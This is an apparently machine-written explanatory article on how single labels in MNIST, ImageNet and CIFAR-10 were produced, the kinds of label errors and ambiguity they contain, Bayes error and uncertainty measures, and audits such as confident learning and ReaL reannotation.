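# Single labels, ambiguous images and measured accuracy in MNIST, ImageNet and similar benchmarks

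## How does a benchmark image get its one label?

An image classification benchmark is a fixed, public collection of images, each with one label from a fixed list of classes. Researchers use it to compare classifiers, programs that take an image and return a class. Two of the best-known benchmarks are MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST, which dates from 1994, has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes. ImageNet, which dates in its present form from 2012, has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. ImageNet is also the name of a parent database of some 14 million images, but "ImageNet accuracy" almost always refers to accuracy on the 1,000-class selection, ImageNet-1k. Both benchmarks are still in use, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported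 metric in visual recognition.

The label that an image received when the creators built the benchmark is its original label. Every score discussed below depends on it.

### What an accuracy figure estimates

The creators of a benchmark divide its images into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A model learns from the training set through an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree, as far as possible, with the labels. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as how large the model should be, and the test set to measure its final score. With ImageNet, however, the organisers of the yearly competition kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, and most researchers have both developed and tested their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs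 and colleagues (2019) therefore use "validation set" and "test set" as synonyms when discussing ImageNet.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the model's first choice equals the original label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the original label is anywhere among the model's five best guesses. The competition's organisers adopted top-5 because each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs was too expensive. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) point out in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a photograph with the label "strawberry" may show a strawberry and an apple. The photograph doesn't show which of the two is the label, but a model with five guesses can name both. Top-5 also counts a photograph of a lone strawberry as correct when four of the five guesses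 are wrong. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested reached 83% top-1 and 96% top-5. Researchers now usually quote top-1.

A benchmark score is meant to estimate generalisation, which is how well a model does on new images. Recht and colleagues define this formally. Let D be the distribution of image–label pairs (x, y) from which the benchmark came, and let f(x) be the model's prediction. The quantity of interest is the probability that f(x) differs from y for a fresh pair from D. Since D is unknown, researchers use the error on a finite test set as a proxy. "Measured generalisation" means test accuracy, taken as an estimate of accuracy on fresh images.

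Chance alone adds little error to the estimate. Recht and colleagues calculate that, for a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. But the formula includes a label, y, as well as an image, x. A new image needs a label before anyone can score an answer to it, and under the definition that label comes from the same kind of procedure as the old ones. Strictly, then, test accuracy estimates how often a model will agree with the output of a labelling procedure. Whether such agreement means that the model recognises what is in the picture depends on the procedure.

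### MNIST: copied digits and screens full of fours

MNIST's digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) recounts that in the late 1980s the Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms and asked NIST for data to test the machines. Each writer filled in a form with 130 digits, 13 of each. NIST collected one set of forms from Census Bureau field staff and a smaller set from 500 high school students.

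The writers copied given strings of characters, but labelling the images still took further work. *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes the different methods used for the two sets. For the Census forms, software cut each field into single characters and matched them in order to the string that the writer had copied. The software cut 11.2% of characters wrongly, and a digit cut in two misaligns the match for the digits after it. Over about six months, one laboratory worker therefore looked at every character individually, next to its proposed class, and kept the class, changed it or discarded the image.

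NIST had no time to repeat that for the students' digits. By then it had a recognition program that was right about 90% of the time, so it used the program's output as provisional labels. A person then viewed up to 1,024 images with the same provisional label on one screen and marked the ones that did not belong. The labels of the unmarked images were final. A person viewed the marked images one at a time and could relabel or reject each one. Relabeled images went back to the group screens for another check.

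Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a sloppy nine that a person would read as a nine in isolation may pass as a four among a thousand fours. They call this effect context ambiguity. Some shapes are ambiguous even in isolation. The paper shows four handwritten shapes that together can stand for all ten digits: one reads as 1 or 7, another as 0, 2, 6 or 8, a third as 3 or 5, and the last as 4 or 9. What the writer meant to write doesn't settle the label either, because writers sometimes swap characters when they copy, or write a wrong one on purpose. NIST never tested the students' set for ambiguity. Wilkinson and colleagues call an accuracy rate on isolated characters meaningless without human performance on the same characters for comparison.

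MNIST combines digits from the two NIST sets. NIST had meant the Census digits for training and the students' digits for testing, but the Census digits are much cleaner, which LeCun, in *MNIST handwritten digit database*, attributes to the difference between the two groups of writers. A model trained on one set and tested on the other would face a different population of writers as well as new images, so LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges mixed the two. Yadav and Bottou (2019) later reconstructed the steps in *Cold Case*. The digits of 250 students went into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, nearly 30,000 digits each, and Census digits brought both sets up to 60,000. The creators shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in an image of 28 by 28. They then cut the test set to 10,000 digits, 5,001 from students and 4,999 from 48 Census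 employees.

The labels passed through all this unchanged. Yadav and Bottou note that the Census digits in the test set are so clean that they contribute little to the total error. So most of the difference in accuracy between good MNIST models must come from the students' half, where a program guessed the labels and someone checked them at a glance on a crowded screen. Wagstaff cites a best accuracy of 99.87%, or 13 disagreements with the labels in 10,000 digits. She also shows a digit labeled 5 that could pass for a 9. It looks less like a 9 beside a clear 9 by the same writer, but an MNIST model is given each digit alone.

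### ImageNet: the query comes first

ImageNet's creators chose the classes first and then found images for each one. They took the classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets, one set per concept, and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. For ImageNet-1k, the organisers chose 1,000 of these concepts so that none is an ancestor of another, which means "dog" and "whippet" cannot both be classes.

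In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) next collected candidate images by sending each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. To get past the engines' limits on results, they added words from the parent concept, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per concept.

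At this point, before any person has looked at the photograph, its label is settled. The image will either enter the benchmark under the concept whose query found it or be left out. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call that concept the proposed label in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*.

Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of image search results were accurate, so they needed people to check the candidate images for ImageNet. They used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw the definition of one concept, with a link to Wikipedia, and a set of candidate images, and had to mark the images that contained an object of that kind. Because the creators wanted variety, the instructions told workers to accept an image even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden, and however many objects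 it contained. The workers did not know what the other 999 classes were.

Several workers judged each image, and an image stayed if it won what Deng and colleagues call a "convincing majority". How many votes this took depended on the class. For each concept the creators first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images, and from those votes they built a table of how likely an image is to be good, given the votes so far. Workers then voted on each remaining image until it reached a set level of confidence. Some of the values for two concepts in the parent database:

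| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |

When two workers agree that an image shows a cat, the label is almost certain. When three agree that it shows a Burmese cat, there is still a one in ten chance that it doesn't. These probabilities appear to be based on the fuller vote on the first sample, so they measure how well a few workers predict the answer of a larger group of similar workers, which is not quite the same as how often the animal is a Burmese cat.

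The roughly 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k came directly from the parent ImageNet database. The organisers later collected more images by the same method and split them at random into 50 validation and 100 test images per class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that they collected these up to three years after the training images.

### Selection frequency

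An image's selection frequency for a proposed class is the share of annotators who say that the image contains that class. Recht and colleagues coined the term when they built ImageNetV2, a new test set made by following ImageNet's procedure. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the class "throne", which WordNet defines as the chair of state for a monarch or bishop. Suppose ten annotators are shown a carved, high-backed chair in a grid of possible thrones, and seven of them mark it. Its selection frequency for "throne" is 0.7. The other three may have taken it for an ordinary armchair or missed it.

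This measurement is rough. If seven out of ten people say yes, the true rate in a very large crowd could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The result also depends on how the task is run. Recht and colleagues found an average selection frequency of 71% for ImageNet's validation images. Engstrom and colleagues got 85% with the same task, but they screened their workers, changed the mix of images in the grids and asked 40 people per image.

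### A yes is not a choice

Selection frequency is also measured separately for each pair of image and class, so an image's values for different classes need not add up to 1. If the carved chair stands in a church, the photograph might score 0.7 in the "throne" grid and 0.9 in a "church" grid. A classifier, however, must return one of 1,000 classes, and its top-1 score depends on whether it returns the class under which the photograph happened to be found.

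The simplest case in which the two tasks give different answers is an image that contains several objects. Volkov and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph originally labeled "computer mouse". When they asked annotators to mark everything that stands out at first sight, the annotators also listed a desk, a computer keyboard, its space bar, a mobile phone, a T-shirt, a hooded sweatshirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes. An annotator asked whether the photograph contains a computer mouse should say yes, but should also say yes if asked about a desk. If a search for "desk" had found the picture first, its label could just as well have been "desk".

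Similar classes cause more errors, because workers can accept an image that belongs to a different class. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees the description of only one, and doesn't know the other 23 are on the list, has little reason to look for the details that separate them. Suppose a search for one breed returns 100 photographs of that breed and 20 of a lookalike, and workers accept nine in ten of each. They keep 90 and 18, so one image in six has the wrong label both before and after the check. This kind of filter removes cars and cartoons very well, but between lookalikes the labels are only as accurate as the search results. This is how a photograph of a sidewinder, which Volkov and colleagues traced to a wildlife biologist in Utah, got into ImageNet as a "Saharan horned viper".

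To test how informative an annotator's approval is, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten per class. For each image, they collected the original label and the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate labels per image. They then asked annotators ImageNet's original question about each candidate separately. Even for images with a single object, annotators as a group often accepted several mutually exclusive labels. In those cases, the search query used to find the image, rather than the annotators' approval, determined its original label, since annotators would have approved rival labels too.

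Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that untrained annotators cannot feasibly choose a label from all 1,000 classes, so they first narrowed the list to a handful of candidates per image. ImageNet's creators had more than a million images to label, and by their own standard they did it well. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors, which means 99.7% of the labels they checked were correct. Later audits, which also asked what other labels might fit, found many more problems.

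## What can be wrong with a single label, and what part of the uncertainty is irreducible?

The problems with single labels fall into five kinds. They are worth distinguishing because each needs a different fix, although one photograph can have more than one of them.

### Five kinds of label problem

An original label is wrong when its class applies to nothing in the image. One ImageNet photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, both of which are ImageNet classes. Volkov and colleagues call this an obvious error. Other wrong labels look reasonable until someone suggests a better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Annotators who were asked only about "quill" had no "feather boa" label to compare it with.

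A multi-object image shows objects from two or more of the benchmark's classes. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "hammer" that also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, so three other labels would also be correct. Volkov and colleagues object to labeling such images by their main object, because prominence is a matter of opinion and many images contain several objects of about equal prominence.

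Two classes overlap when nobody can tell their members apart or when the same object can belong to both. ImageNet's classes "sunglasses" and "sunglass" both contain photographs of ordinary sunglasses. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces the pair to WordNet, which defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires with the sun's rays. ImageNet's creators lost that meaning when they collected the images. To find similar problems, Kisel and colleagues clustered the classes on which a strong model made many errors and checked the clusters by hand. They list 151 classes in 48 groups. Some are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook". In other groups, one class includes another (every bathtub is a tub) or is a part of another (a sports car has car wheels). The list also includes pairs of objects that mostly appear together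 in images, such as sea anemones and anemone fish.

Only an expert can identify some classes, because most annotators don't know how to use the information in the picture. The sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper" is one example. The two snakes evolved separately to look alike, and Volkov and colleagues describe them as nearly identical to non-experts. European polecats and domestic ferrets are also hard to tell apart. Polecats tend to have darker fur, more muscle and a clear white face mask, but the two interbreed, so even experts sometimes struggle. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues found that 40% of the validation images labeled "polecat" show domestic ferrets.

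An ambiguous image does not contain enough information for anyone to decide between classes. In one validation image labeled "mink", the animal's identifying features are not visible, and an expert thought it was most likely a mink but possibly a marten. In another, the animal is too far away to identify. Handwriting provides simpler examples, such as the shape in Wilkinson and colleagues' paper that could be either a 4 or a 9.

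### The label distribution and the Bayes error

Treating the label as partly random helps show how far these problems limit a classifier. The label distribution p(y|x) is the probability of each label y given the image x. For a clear photograph of a zebra, almost all the probability is on one class. For the shape that could be a 4 or a 9, the probabilities might be 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". If the labelling procedure were repeated many times on that shape, about 60% of the labels would be "4".

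A classifier that answers "4" will then match the label 60% of the time, and one that answers "9" will match it 40% of the time. The best any classifier can do is to choose the most probable label, and its chance of being right is then the largest value in the label distribution, max p(y|x). The average of this value over all images, written E[max p(y|x)], is the highest accuracy that any classifier can expect. What is left over is the Bayes error:

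Bayes error = 1 − E[max p(y|x)]

Suppose 2% of the digits in a set have a 60% chance of one label and a 40% chance of another, and the rest are clear. The best possible classifier gets all the clear digits right and 60% of the others, so its expected accuracy is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992, and the Bayes error is 0.8%. In a test set of 10,000 such digits, about 200 are ambiguous and the best classifier will miss about 80 of them. The number of misses varies by chance, usually between 66 and 94, so a score of 99.3% would be unsurprising. A score of 99.87%, the best that Wagstaff cites for MNIST, would be almost impossible. Unless the developers of that model tuned it to the test set, MNIST's labels must be less uncertain than the labels in this example.

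Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice. Developers usually train classifiers on a more demanding measure, cross-entropy loss, for which the model has to give every class a probability. The loss on an image is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the image's label. If a model gives the 60/40 shape exactly 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9", its expected loss is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats

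Suppose 2% of the digits in a dataset are ambiguous, each labelled "4" with probability 0.6 and "9" with probability 0.4, and the rest have only one possible label. On an ambiguous digit, a model that reports 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected log loss of 0.673 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and no other prediction does better. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*: expected loss is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, and that minimum is the entropy of those probabilities. A model that puts 0.99 on "4" and 0.01 on "9" is right just as often, but its expected loss is 1.85 nats because its loss is large whenever the label is "9". Averaged over all the digits, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.02 × 0.673, or about 0.013 nats.

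Two images can have the same limit on accuracy but different floors on cross-entropy. An image with 60% on one class and 10% on each of four others has the same accuracy limit as one split 60/40 between two classes, but its cross-entropy floor is higher, at 1.23 nats.

### What would remove the uncertainty?

Something different would remove the uncertainty in each of the five cases, so the floor is not a fixed property of the images.

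| Problem | What would remove it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label ("pier") | A second look, with the alternatives in view | A sharper image |
| Multi-object image ("hammer") | Several labels, or a crop around one object | An expert |
| Overlapping classes ("sunglass") | Merging the classes, or accepting either label | A sharper image or an expert |
| Class that only an expert can identify (sidewinder) | An expert, or the photographer's own record | More votes from untrained people |
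| Ambiguous image (hidden mink) | A better photograph of the same animal | A better class list |

More training images would not settle any of these cases. A model trained on ten million photographs of sunglasses still can't determine whether the next one came from a search for "sunglass" or for "sunglasses". Laptops and notebooks are almost as hard to distinguish. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified 45% of the training images labeled "laptop" as "notebook" and only 36% as "laptop". If the two classes are truly indistinguishable, any classifier would be expected to misclassify about 50 of their 100 validation images, which lowers top-1 accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Merging the classes would remove this loss.

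For the sidewinder, the answer depends on who does the labelling, even if the images and class list stay the same. Untrained annotators might split evenly between the two snakes, while herpetologists would nearly all choose the same one. Asking a thousand more untrained people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't reduce the disagreement.

Reducing the uncertainty from an ambiguous image requires changing the input. MNIST's digits are shrunken copies of NIST's larger originals, so some that are ambiguous in MNIST may be clear in NIST. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty, notes that more information about each example lowers this uncertainty on average but can raise it for a particular example. For instance, a sharper version of a blurred digit that everyone reads as a 9 may show a small gap at the top, so that it could also be a 4.

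A label can be wrong without being uncertain. Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no class for kayaks, so a model that answers "canoe" when given a kayak will usually match the label. But if annotators or software occasionally attach a random label to a clear photograph, the label distribution for clear photographs spreads out, and the Bayes error rises even though anyone could name the object.

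"Irreducible" here means irreducible for a particular input, class list and rule for producing labels. If any of these changes, the label distribution changes too, and the Bayes error may change.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The Bayes error is the error that would remain if a model had no epistemic uncertainty.

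*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a group of models. The total uncertainty about an image is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part, and it measures how much the models disagree.

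Suppose five networks have trained on the same digits from different random starting points, and each gives the 4-or-9 shape a 60% probability of being a 4 and a 40% probability of being a 9. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and so does each separate prediction. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Suppose the same networks then receive a picture of a shoe, and three assign 100% to "4" while two assign 100% to "9". The average is again 60/40, with an entropy of 0.673 nats, but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

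The distinction is popular but much criticized. One complaint is that "aleatoric" covers too much. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the word to any task with several plausible answers, whatever the reason, and gives multi-object ImageNet images as an example. This usage is consistent, but it groups the hammer with the hidden mink, even though a few more labels would resolve the hammer and only a better photograph would help with the mink.

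In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue that the usual distinction between irreducible (aleatoric) and reducible (epistemic) uncertainty makes sense only within a fixed setting, and that uncertainty can change type when the setting changes. In their example, two classes overlap when only one feature is known but separate completely when a second is added. Adding the feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data.

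Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers also use each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the uncertainty a model would still have after training on unlimited data, or an estimate of that remaining uncertainty from the available models. These quantities can differ. In ImageNet, for example, images labeled "canoe" are mostly canoes in the training set and all kayaks in the validation set, so the label distribution for a picture of a kayak differs between the two sets.

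Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict too. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) gives the example of a learner that has ruled out all but two hypotheses, which confidently predict opposite answers. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain.

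Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure and the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In the small example used for the proof, there are two kinds of input, and all the training data is of the first kind. A single hidden coin toss determines the label of every input of the second kind only. The training data contains no information about the coin, so adding more of it never reduces the model's uncertainty about the second kind of input, though one labeled example of that kind would remove it. The standard measure classes this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition requires epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data. Young therefore treats reducibility as depending on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one is allowed to collect. This applies to classes that only experts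 can identify. Another million labels from untrained workers would do little to separate the snake classes, but a few hundred from a herpetologist might help a lot.

People use epistemic scores to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, but *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which aleatoric scores detected them better.

### Ambiguous-MNIST

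Testing whether a method can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity requires images that are known to be ambiguous, and standard benchmarks have few of them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Ambiguous-MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They started with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds images from such codes. They blended the codes of two MNIST digits and rebuilt the blend as an image of a shape partway between the two.

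To label the new shapes, Mukhoti and colleagues ran a group of ordinary MNIST classifiers on each one and drew several labels at random from the group's predicted probabilities. They used the group's disagreement to filter out images that did not look like digits. They then selected images class by class to get a wide range of ambiguity, since some digits are easier to confuse than others. They also combined Ambiguous-MNIST and MNIST in equal parts to make another dataset, Dirty-MNIST.

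When models were trained on larger and larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, the entropy of their predictions stayed roughly the same, as one would expect if it reflects ambiguity in the images, while the test images became more familiar by a separate measure. In another experiment, confusing the two types of uncertainty lowered accuracy. A model started with 20 labeled digits and chose five more at a time from a pool that held 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. When it chose the images with the highest predictive entropy, which ambiguity also raises, its accuracy peaked at about 50%. When it chose the least familiar images, it reached 70% with 240 labels.

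*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 thesis, still uses Ambiguous-MNIST, combining it with MNIST and with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Ambiguous-MNIST is very convenient because its creators drew the labels from a known distribution. But it contains only one of the five label problems, and its labels come from networks, so people might produce a different label distribution for the same shapes.

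### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

For real images, nobody knows the label distribution. The natural way to estimate it is to ask many people to label each image and use their vote shares as probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, do this for two-class problems. If an image has probability c of belonging to one class, the best possible classifier is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. Averaging these error probabilities over the images gives an estimate of the Bayes error. The calculation needs only the class probabilities, not a classifier or the images themselves. With exact probabilities for 10,000 images, the estimate would be within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error at 95% confidence.

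Vote shares only approximate the true label probabilities, and this makes the estimate of the Bayes error too low. With one vote per image, every share is 0 or 1 and the estimate is always zero, so this method can't estimate a benchmark's Bayes error from single labels. With ten votes on an image that is truly 50/50, the smaller share averages about 0.38 instead of 0.5, because chance usually puts one side ahead. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this bias shrinks quickly as votes are added, except for images close to 50/50. They apply the result to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, with about 50 votes per test image. If the Bayes error is no higher than the best model's error, the bias is below 0.3 percentage points. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues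 allowed a bias of up to 56 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the voters may not be reproducing the process that made the labels. Ishida and colleagues encountered this when they divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. They compared their estimates of the Bayes error with the error of a Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier. The model's error was lower than the estimate in all four cases, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the model had in effect memorised the test set, but it also stayed below the estimate on a fresh set of similar images, where its error was much higher.

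CIFAR-10's creators searched for images by class name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to remove the mislabeled ones. The voters saw only the shrunken images, without the search term or the full-sized photograph, and had to choose among ten classes. This probably explains why their votes were more divided than the original labels would be. The vote shares therefore estimate the label distribution for a harder task than the original labeling.

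For a fair comparison, Ishida and colleagues also scored the model against labels drawn at random from the votes. If 80% of voters chose one class for an image, a model that gives that class is still wrong 20% of the time. With these labels, the Vision Transformer's error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error. The model had come close to the Bayes error for the voters' labels, but that error is not a lower limit for the original labels.

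One could try to correct the votes using the original labels. Ushio and colleagues warn that the corrected probabilities can be calibrated and still give the wrong Bayes error. Calibrated means that, for example, 70% of the images given a 70% probability of a class have that label. In a set of clear photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, giving every image a 50% probability of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a Bayes error of 50% when the true figure is zero. Isotonic calibration replaces the vote shares with new probabilities without reversing their order. They prove that it gives the right answer with enough data, provided the vote shares correctly rank the images from least to most likely to belong to the class.

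ImageNet's original labels also contain information that people voting on new labels lack. Beyer and colleagues note that the original labels of animal photographs partly reflect expert opinion, because the images came from expert websites. They therefore counted the original label of each animal image as an extra vote when they collected new votes.

The search query matters even more for images with several objects. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the original label if it knew every valid label for an image and picked one at random. For the class "desktop computer", whose images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, it would match about 30% of the time. Recent models easily exceed that rate, which would be an upper limit only if the original label were also a random pick from the valid ones, with nothing in the photograph to hint at which search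 had found it.

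## How are faulty labels found, and how many are there?

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, so there are 50 million image-class pairs to check. Nobody has checked them all by hand. Instead, auditors use models to pick out suspicious images for people to check, or to propose a few classes for each image so that people don't have to search through all 1,000. Both methods can miss errors that don't show up in the models' output.

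### Confident learning

Confident learning is an algorithm that compares a dataset's labels with a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied it to ten benchmarks, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then asked people to check the results.

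The algorithm needs probabilities from a model that was not trained on the labels being checked, since a model that has learned a wrong label may repeat it. Northcutt and colleagues took a model trained on the training set, trained it further on part of the test set, and used it to predict labels for the rest. They repeated this with different parts held out until every test image had a prediction.

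Next, the algorithm sets a threshold for each class j, equal to the average probability that the model gives j over all images labeled j. An image with some other label counts as a likely j if the model gives j at least that much probability. If an image meets the thresholds of several classes, it counts only for the most probable one.

Suppose a test set has 100 digits labeled "4" and 100 labeled "9". On average, the model gives the first group a 0.90 probability of being a 4 and the second group a 0.80 probability of being a 9, so those are the two thresholds. The counts might look like this:

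| | Likely "4" | Likely "9" | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "4" | 72 | 3 | 25 |
| Labeled "9" | 1 | 49 | 50 |

The algorithm ignores the last column and scales each row back up to 100. The first row becomes 96 and 4, and the second becomes 2 and 98. It therefore estimates that six of the 200 labels, or 3%, are wrong.

The algorithm scores each image by taking the probability of the image's own label and subtracting the highest probability of any other class. A digit labeled "4" that gets 0.05 for "4" and 0.93 for "9" scores −0.88. The algorithm flags the six digits with the lowest scores.

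Separate thresholds matter because models often assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. In the example, a probability of 0.82 is strong evidence for a 9 but not for a 4. The method also assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on an image's true class. It allows for tigers being labeled "cheetah" more often than "CD player", but it assumes that a blurred photo of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

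A flagged image may still be correctly labeled, so Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers, together with clear examples of the original class and of the alternative the model rated most likely. Each worker chose one of the two classes, both or neither. The label counted as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose only the original class.

This confirmed faulty labels for 15 of the 100 flagged images in MNIST, 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, and 2,916 of 5,440 in ImageNet. Many of the flagged images with good labels were unusual, such as a view from inside a cockpit labeled "airplane".

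Not all of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, about 6% of the validation set, are wrong labels in the sense used here. Most workers preferred the model's class for 1,428 images and saw neither class in 293, so a majority rejected the labels of 1,721 images, or 3.4% of the validation set. In another 597, most workers saw both classes, so the original label is correct but incomplete. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

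The method can't count errors in images it doesn't flag. To estimate these, Northcutt and colleagues had more careful reviewers examine one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from each class, where both existed. These reviewers looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, while the workers had spent five. They found problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, the 16% rate adds about 14 percentage points to the paper's estimate, raising it from 6% to about 20%.

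That 20% also includes images that show both classes. The reviewers did not see the original class in 28% of flagged images and 7% of unflagged ones, or about 9% of the whole validation set. The 6% and 20% figures therefore differ mostly in how much of the validation set the audit covered, and both count multi-object images along with wrong labels.

### Fifteen digits

The 15 errors in MNIST's test set are only 0.15% of its labels, but good MNIST models make very few mistakes. The predictions of the best model Wagstaff cites differ from 13 labels, so they must match at least two of the 15 that the audit counted as errors.

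For two of those digits, the workers reached no majority, so the labels may be fine. For the other 13, most workers rejected the label. A model that read those 13 digits as the workers did, and matched every other label, would be marked wrong 13 times, the same as that best model. The true number of wrong labels could be higher, because workers looked at only 100 of the 10,000 digits, or lower, because some of the shapes may be ambiguous. Either way, the faulty labels are about as numerous as the best model's remaining errors, so matching a few more labels is almost no evidence that a model reads handwriting better.

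People's votes on CIFAR-10's test images allow a second check. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts a label as wrong when the most common vote is for another class, which is true of 0.8% of the images, or about 80. Confident learning found only 54 wrong labels, and in 32 of those cases the workers reached no majority. The votes cover every test image, but the voters saw only the shrunken photographs, so some of the 80 labels may be correct.

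### ReaL: a shortlist of classes

Beyer and colleagues wanted people to compare several possible labels at once. For their reannotation, ReaL (for "Reassessed Labels"), they started by using 19 image models to generate candidate labels. The list for each image always included the original label, along with each model's highest-scoring class and any other classes to which a model gave unusually high scores.

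This produced about 13 proposals per image, too many for people to judge carefully. To shorten the list, Beyer and colleagues had five computer vision experts label 256 images, then searched for the group of models whose proposals best matched those labels. The group they found had six models, and its proposals included 97% of the experts' labels and averaged 7.4 per image.

If all six models agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without human review. This left 24,889 images, about half the validation set, for people to check. Five raters saw each image with up to eight proposed classes and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each class. They were supposed to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure.

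Beyer and colleagues combined the raters' answers with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which gives reliable raters more weight even when nobody knows in advance which ones are reliable. It starts from a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater says yes when the provisional answer is yes and when it is no, uses those rates to recompute the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

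Suppose a careful rater says yes to 95% of the classes that are present and 5% of those that are not. A yes then multiplies the odds that the class is present by 19, and a no divides them by 19. A careless rater says yes to 80% of the classes that are present and 60% of those that are not, so a yes multiplies the odds by only 1.33. If two careless raters say yes and the careful one says no, the class wins the majority vote, but the combined evidence is about 11 to 1 against it.

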